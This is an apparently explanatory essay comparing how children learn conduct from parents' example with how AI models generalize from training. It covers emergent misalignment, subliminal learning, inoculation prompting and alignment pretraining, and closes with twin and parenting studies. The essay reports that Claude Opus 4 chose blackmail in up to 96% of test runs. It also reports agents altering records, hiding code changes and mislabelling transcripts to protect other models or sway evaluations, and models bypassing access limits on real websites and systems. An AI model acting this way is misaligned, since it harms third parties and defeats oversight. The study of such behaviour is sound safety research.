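In August 2026, Li, Dai and colleagues argued in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the spread of harmful behavior beyond the training examples is much less mysterious than talk of evil characters makes it seem. Before fine-tuning, they measured how closely the model's internal activity on each of 822 questions resembled its activity on the training examples. After fine-tuning, the model gave more harmful answers to the questions closer to the examples. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and harm was −0.73.

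The researchers also instructed ordinary models to act as evil characters and found no such pattern. They conclude that fine-tuning does something different, because a change of character should affect answers to questions far from the training data as well as those close to it. Their evidence counts against a complete change of character, but a model might still show a bad character mainly in situations that resemble its training.

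Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, looked for a numerical rule. They fine-tuned five models in many different ways and compared how often each misbehaved in the field it had trained on with how often it did so elsewhere. The two rates followed roughly this relationship:

Φ⁻¹(*p*_outside) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(*p*_inside)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a rate to a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The slope β measures how much bad conduct spreads. If β is 0.5, an increase in the rate of bad conduct from 50% to 84% inside the field could go with an increase from 16% to 31% outside it.

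For each pair of fields, models of different sizes and from different companies fell close to the same line. When the researchers left a model out of the fit, the line predicted that model's results less well, typically explaining 67% of the variation in unsafe advice and 94% in sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). Sycophancy also spread to other fields, where it was about as common as in the training field.

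Common ways of limiting what a model learns reduced misconduct outside the training task mainly by reducing how well the model learned the task itself. However, updating only the last three layers of the network let models learn unsafe medical advice with less spread to other subjects. A developer who wants good conduct to transfer would want more spread, and these experiments don't show whether training the early layers would increase it.

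### Stories about villains and answers from an assistant

If models learn bad characters from human writing, training them further on such writing might bring those characters out. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues tested this in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026). They identified internal features that could cause misalignment and searched a million web documents for text that activated those features. The documents they found included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and control, and cynical or mocking opinion pieces.

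The researchers turned these documents into training examples by using a language model to write a matching question for each one and tidy up the text. Training on up to 1,000 of these examples produced misaligned answers at most 4.58% of the time, and the model with that rate gave incoherent answers another 32% of the time. The researchers then used a language model to write new questions and answers from the same documents. Training on these raised misalignment to as much as 10.42%, with far less incoherence.

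The content still mattered, since machine-written pairs based on random documents usually had a smaller effect. But the human text had to be turned into something an assistant might say. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning connects a bad character the model already knows to the role of assistant, rather than teaching it a new one. On this account, a model learns how villains behave from reading about them, but it learns to act like one with users when it is trained on villainous answers given by the assistant.

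Another possibility is that machine-written phrasing is easier for a model to learn from. The human documents also had questions attached, so the layout alone can't explain the difference. To separate the two possibilities, researchers would need bad answers that people had written specifically as an assistant's replies. Wang and colleagues similarly found that human-written data caused broad misalignment only when the trained model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

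### Documents about good and bad AIs

Text about AIs may be an exception, because a model can apply it to the assistant even when the assistant isn't speaking. *Alignment Pretraining*, published in January 2026, tested this idea on four models with 6.9 billion parameters each, trained largely from scratch. The researchers trained one on ordinary text and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus machine-written documents about AIs facing high-stakes choices, which made up about 1% of the total. The AIs chose well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

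The researchers then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions. The table shows how often it chose the misaligned one.

| Pretraining text | Scenarios the documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

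Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones, and the effect carried over to scenarios the documents didn't cover. Adding good examples also helped more than removing discussion of AI. Many of the good documents describe an AI that considers the harmful action and rejects it. A model trained on almost no text about AIs in such situations has no example to follow.

All four models then went through the same further training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about good AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model that had read ordinary text. The model that had read about bad AIs also did better than the ordinary-text model, possibly because early exposure to bad behaviour made that behaviour easier to correct in later training.

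These figures come from multiple-choice questions, and choosing the right option is much easier than behaving well over a long task. In OpenAI's more realistic tests, documents about good AIs had no clear advantage over documents about bad ones. Pretraining on documents about good AIs also did not prevent emergent misalignment when the researchers later fine-tuned models on narrow bad examples. Stories about good AIs, such as those Anthropic uses, may therefore give a model a better starting character without protecting it from bad demonstrations later.

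### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers can try to keep bad lessons out of a model by checking its training examples. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that this isn't always enough. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives an example of their method:

1. Researchers instruct a teacher model to be obsessed with cats.
2. The teacher continues sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982."
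3. Researchers train a student model on those sequences, which never mention cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student chose cats more often than before. Cloud and colleagues called this *subliminal learning*, in which a trait passes from one model to another through data that doesn't mention it. They found it in several OpenAI models and in a small open model. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often pick up related traits as well as the teacher's own.

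Cloud and colleagues explained this mathematically for a teacher and student that start from the same weights. A simplified version runs as follows. Let *d* be the small changes in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let *g* measure how much one particular output depends on each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the original model's by about *g*·*d*. Training the student to match that output changes its weights by η(*g*·*d*)*g*, where η is a positive number that sets the size of the step. We can check whether this moves the student towards the teacher by multiplying it by *d*:

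η(*g*·*d*)*g* · *d* = η(*g*·*d*)²

A square is never negative, so a small enough training step on the teacher's output can't move the student in the opposite direction from the teacher's change, whatever the output is about. Even training on a sequence of numbers from a teacher that likes cats can make the student like cats slightly more.

This argument holds only if the two models share their starting weights, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the effect is most consistent between models that do. But in October 2026, Tang, Anand and Paulo reported in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that shared weights aren't strictly necessary. When teacher and student started as the same small model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's animal more strongly than any student in a comparison group did. When the two had different starting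 weights and were pretrained on data in a different order, 19% did, usually by a very small amount.

Part of the signal lies in which numbers the teacher uses most. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random ones in which each number appeared as often as it had in the originals. This preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in one model family and at most 36% in another. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* links the phenomenon to LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small addition to a model instead of all its weights, but Tang and colleagues also observed it when they trained all the weights.

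Subliminal learning differs from working out a demonstrator's character, because the student becomes more like the teacher even though no reader could tell from the numbers that the teacher likes cats. When a developer trains one model on another's answers, the demonstrator's traits may therefore matter even if every answer looks fine. Subliminal learning probably doesn't explain why Claude's rewritten advice reduced blackmail, because the unedited advice also came from Claude and barely helped.

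### Changing what a bad example teaches

Developers sometimes have to train a model on examples that contain something bad along with something useful. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) showed that developers can limit how much of the bad part the model learns by adding an instruction that asks for it during training, then removing the instruction afterward.

In a simple test, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on maths questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training examples included no instruction about this, the model learned both habits. When each example began with "You always speak in Spanish," the model answered other questions in English but still often used capitals.

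The same method works on emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to training examples of insecure code. The trained model gave far fewer harmful answers on other subjects when tested without the instruction, though it still wrote insecure code. An instruction with similar wording that didn't mention any flaw in the code did not have this benefit, so the meaning of the instruction matters.

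Marks and colleagues compare this to a school play. A child praised for bullying learns to be a bully, but a child praised for playing a bully on stage learns to act. The comparison fits the security course well, because the request gives the assistant a good reason to write bad code. It fits the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" less well, because that instruction makes the assistant's motives worse.

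Tan and colleagues' explanation, which covers both cases, is that training changes a model more when the model gives an example a low probability. Suppose a model would give a certain bad answer with probability π = 0.1%, and the instruction raises π to 90%. The loss, −log π, falls from 6.9 to 0.1. Because the instruction already makes the bad answer likely, training puts much less pressure on the model to change its general behavior.

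The same reasoning suggests that if every example of honesty begins with an instruction to be honest, a model may learn to be honest mainly when told to. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem by removing their extra instruction before training.

Inoculation with an evil instruction also seems to work when the training examples are less wicked than the instruction implies. Tan and colleagues found emergent misalignment in a model trained only to express unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and the evil instruction reduced it. They suggest that the model had somehow inferred bad intent from the answers. Perhaps the strange tastes alone made the assistant seem unlike its usual helpful self.

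However, inoculation may hide bad conduct instead of preventing it. Tan and colleagues' inoculated models still showed broad misalignment when given some instructions, including "You write insecure code," which contains no request for harm on other subjects. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes similar findings by Dubiński and colleagues. Models looked well behaved on general tests after inoculation, mixing in good data or later training on harmless examples, but they still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original training examples. A developer who tests such a model only on ordinary questions could easily conclude that the bad lesson is gone.

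## Observations of families and of released AI models

Rushton's second test came eight weeks after the first, which is long for an experiment on children's giving. But good conduct has to last for years, in conditions that no experimenter chose, and the main way to find out whether it does is to observe people and AI models outside experiments. Observation is much worse than experiments at showing why they behave as they do. If the girl who saw her father give a coin is generous at fifteen, that might be because of his genes rather than his example, since nobody assigns children to generous fathers at random. Similarly, developers don't release two versions of a model that differ only in whether one learned from examples.

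### Parents and their children's kindness

A 2021 meta-analysis of 29 studies, covering 14,627 children and teenagers, compared how parents treated their children with the children's *prosocial behaviour*, meaning how much they shared, helped, cooperated and comforted others. Better parenting was weakly correlated with more prosocial behaviour, at 0.12 for mothers and 0.10 for fathers, each after allowing for the other parent. If we treat 0.12 as an ordinary correlation, a child whose mother's parenting is in the better half has about a 54% chance of being in the more prosocial half of children, compared with 50% if there were no link.

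The link was about as strong in teenagers as in younger children. It was not significantly weaker in studies that measured parenting first and the children's behaviour later. That fits the idea that parents have a lasting influence, although 29 studies are too few to rule out a moderate decline. Most of the families were Western and middle-class or richer, with two parents at home.

These numbers may understate parents' overall influence, because each one excludes whatever the two parents have in common and ratings of behaviour are crude. *The prosocial personality and its facets* notes that different kinds of prosocial behaviour don't always go together, so a child who shares readily may not comfort a crying classmate.

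A bigger problem for our purposes is that the meta-analysis didn't measure the example parents set. It sorted parenting into warmth, harshness and control, and left the question of whether prosocial parents have prosocial children to later research. Parents do set an example of kindness when they are warm to a child, and of hitting when they smack her. But a warm parent may also praise more, and a child may listen more carefully to a parent she likes. The meta-analysis also counts setting rules and giving reasons as good control. Its correlations therefore don't separate example from instruction, reasons and reward.

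Children can also influence their parents, as seemed to happen in the sticker experiment, since it is easier to be warm towards a child who shares her toys. Measuring parenting first doesn't remove this problem, because a child who is kind at seven was probably kind at five, and her parents may have been responding to that. And when a mother rates both her own parenting and her child's behaviour, a cheerful view of the family will raise both ratings. The meta-analysis didn't test how much this mattered.

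*Annual Research Review*, a survey of research on early conduct problems, explains that genes which make a child more likely to misbehave may also make her parent harsher. Harshness and misbehaviour would then go together even if neither caused the other. A child's inherited temper can also provoke the harshness. According to the review, several studies suggest that such processes explain part of the link between parenting and conduct problems. The same could be true of kindness. A father and daughter might both be quick to notice that a man is hungry because they share genes, even if she had never seen her father give anyone a coin.

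### Twins and adopted children

Twins offer one way to separate genes from upbringing. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Let *A* be the share of the differences between children that comes from genes, and *C* the share that comes from surroundings that make twins alike, such as having the same father. In the simplest model, the correlations between twins are

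*r*(identical) = *A* + *C*

*r*(fraternal) = ½*A* + *C*

Whatever remains, 1 − *A* − *C*, comes from experiences that make twins differ, and from errors of measurement.

Hur and Rushton (2007), in *Genetic and environmental contributions to prosocial behaviour*, fitted a model of this kind to mothers' ratings of 514 pairs of South Korean twins aged two to nine. The best fit attributed 55% of the variation to genes (*A*) and none to the shared home (*C*). By the equations above, that corresponds to correlations of 0.55 for identical twins and about 0.28 for fraternal twins. If genes had accounted for 35% and the shared home for 20%, identical twins would still have correlated at 0.55, but fraternal twins at about 0.38.

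This result is compatible with the small correlations in the meta-analysis, though it seems to count against teaching by example. Twins who watch the same generous father should become alike in generosity whatever their genes, but the effect may be too small for this study to detect. A correlation of 0.12 corresponds to about 1.4% of the differences between children (0.12 squared), and 514 pairs of twins are far too few to distinguish 1.4% from zero. The shared home also appeared to matter more at younger ages, though not to a statistically significant degree.

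Twin studies can miss the effects of example in two other ways. If one twin copies their father and the other ignores him, his example makes them less alike, so the model doesn't count it as an effect of the shared home. Twin studies also explain only differences between children. If every parent in a town queues for the bus and every child learns to queue from them, the children don't differ in this habit, so a twin study can't detect the effect of their parents' example.

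A more direct method compares identical twins whose parents treat them differently. If the twin who gets more physical punishment also behaves worse, genetic differences can't be the reason, though the worse behaviour may have come first. This method works for studying punishment, which parents direct at one child, but is much less useful for studying the example parents set, since both twins usually see it.

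Adoption studies come closer to separating parents' influence from their genes. *Developmental profiles of child behavior problems from 18 months to 8 years* explains that when children resemble their unrelated adoptive parents, the resemblance must come from life after birth, provided the design's assumptions hold. (One would be that agencies don't match children to similar families.) The study found that structured parenting protected children against behaviour problems, to a degree that depended on their genetic risk. So parenting can matter without shared genes, but this is evidence about avoiding bad behaviour, not about kindness. Hur and Rushton counted more than 50 twin and adoption studies of antisocial behaviour by 2007, and far fewer of prosocial behaviour.

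Even a perfect adoption study of generosity would not by itself show how much children learn from their parents' example, because adoptive parents also explain and praise generosity. To isolate the effect of example, researchers would have to record what parents do for other people separately from what they tell their children and what they reward.

### Test scores of released Claude models

AI developers can put every model they release through the same test, which nobody can do with families. In one such test, the blackmail scenario from Anthropic's training experiments, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in up to 96% of runs. In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues reported that Claude models had scored zero since Haiku 4.5.

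The improvement is large, but how much we can learn from it depends on what each model was trained on. Kutasov and colleagues report that only two of the released models were trained on scenarios built to resemble the test.

| Released model | Blackmail rate | Trained on scenarios like the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | up to 96% | No |
| Sonnet 4.5 | near 0% | Yes |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0% | Yes |
| Opus 4.5 and later, up to May 2026 | 0% | No |

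Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 and later models did. If the girl's father rehearsed with her outside the shop every morning, her giving a coin there would be little evidence of how she behaves at school. Practice of this kind can even do harm, because it removes the visible symptom that would have alerted developers to a problem.

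The zeros on the blackmail scenario from Opus 4.5 onwards are better evidence, because those models had to generalize good conduct from different material. The evidence is still imperfect. The scenario attracted a lot of attention after Anthropic published it in 2025, so the training data of models pretrained since then may include discussion of it and of the right answer.

A model that scores zero may also fail on rare occasions. If it blackmailed no one in 1,000 runs, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, since a model with that rate would have about a 5% chance of the same result. At that rate, a million similar situations would produce about 3,000 threats, and the calculation doesn't cover situations unlike the test.

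Anthropic followed up the blackmail research with case studies in new simulated settings, published on its Alignment Science Blog. Among other things, AI agents altered records, hid a change to some code and mislabelled a transcript, in some cases to protect another model or influence an evaluation. A model could do all of this and still get a perfect score on the original test, which only covered blackmail.

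### Unintended actions on real systems

Another weakness of simulations is that a model may treat them as fiction. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites in ways nobody had intended. Claude bypassed access restrictions, submitted a sensitive form that it shouldn't have, and in some cases exploited a basic software flaw. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

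Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than four earlier incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but someone had misconfigured it and they could reach the real internet. These incidents are hard to judge as conduct. A model that breaks into a system it believes is simulated has made a different sort of mistake from one that knowingly breaks into a real system, though we might still expect it to stop once it notices evidence that the system is real.

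The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5, a later model than Haiku 4.5, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. A false belief about the internet connection is a less obvious excuse here, because the institute had deliberately switched on internet access. The institute ran the model without the protections against hacking that Anthropic adds to its general-release models, so we can't infer from the result how often customers would see such behaviour. But good conduct learned in training was not enough by itself in this setting.

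The measured rate of such failures depends almost entirely on the denominator. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts that found the four incidents and nothing else as severe, a rate of about one in 120 million. An earlier search covered only the roughly 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic thought that Claude might have reached the internet during a hacking test. It found three incidents, or one in 47,000. In the institute's test, the rate was about one in five.

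The first figure is so low mainly because most of those transcripts gave the model no opportunity to do anything of the kind. The one-in-five figure is high because it comes from a single difficult task with the protections removed. Neither is an estimate of how Claude behaves in general.

The searches can also miss incidents. The first search missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident. In the larger search, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had selected for signs of internet access. A Claude model might overlook conduct that another Claude model treated as acceptable.

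In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which studies what happens inside neural networks, has found that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a researcher's overall judgement, not a measured rate, but Lindsey works at the company that reported the perfect scores. The judgement is compatible with those scores, because training on advice did transfer to the blackmail test, but the same models could still fail to behave well in situations unlike either the training or the test.

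### What caused the scores and the failures

The record of released models does not support crediting the good scores to example or blaming the failures on it. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Anthropic trains Claude on documents about its constitution, on conversations that demonstrate good answers to hard questions, and by reward in a varied set of situations, and all three reduce misbehaviour. Between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, the company also made more ordinary improvements to its data and rewards. We see only the combined result, as we do with a parent who gives, explains and praises.

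The failures also have several plausible causes. A model rewarded for finishing tasks might learn to treat a locked page as an obstacle to get around. Or it could have picked up the habit by imitation, as Ren and colleagues suspect of the models that copied persistent maths solutions. We can't tell which from a transcript of Claude getting round a restriction.

Investigators can look for clues in the reasoning a model writes down before it acts, but this is becoming less dependable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The team is working on ways to read a model's internal activity instead, which might reveal what the model was trying to do at the time. Finding out which part of its training was responsible would still require a comparison with a model trained without that part, but Anthropic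 has applied its new training methods to every Claude model it has released since Opus 4.5.
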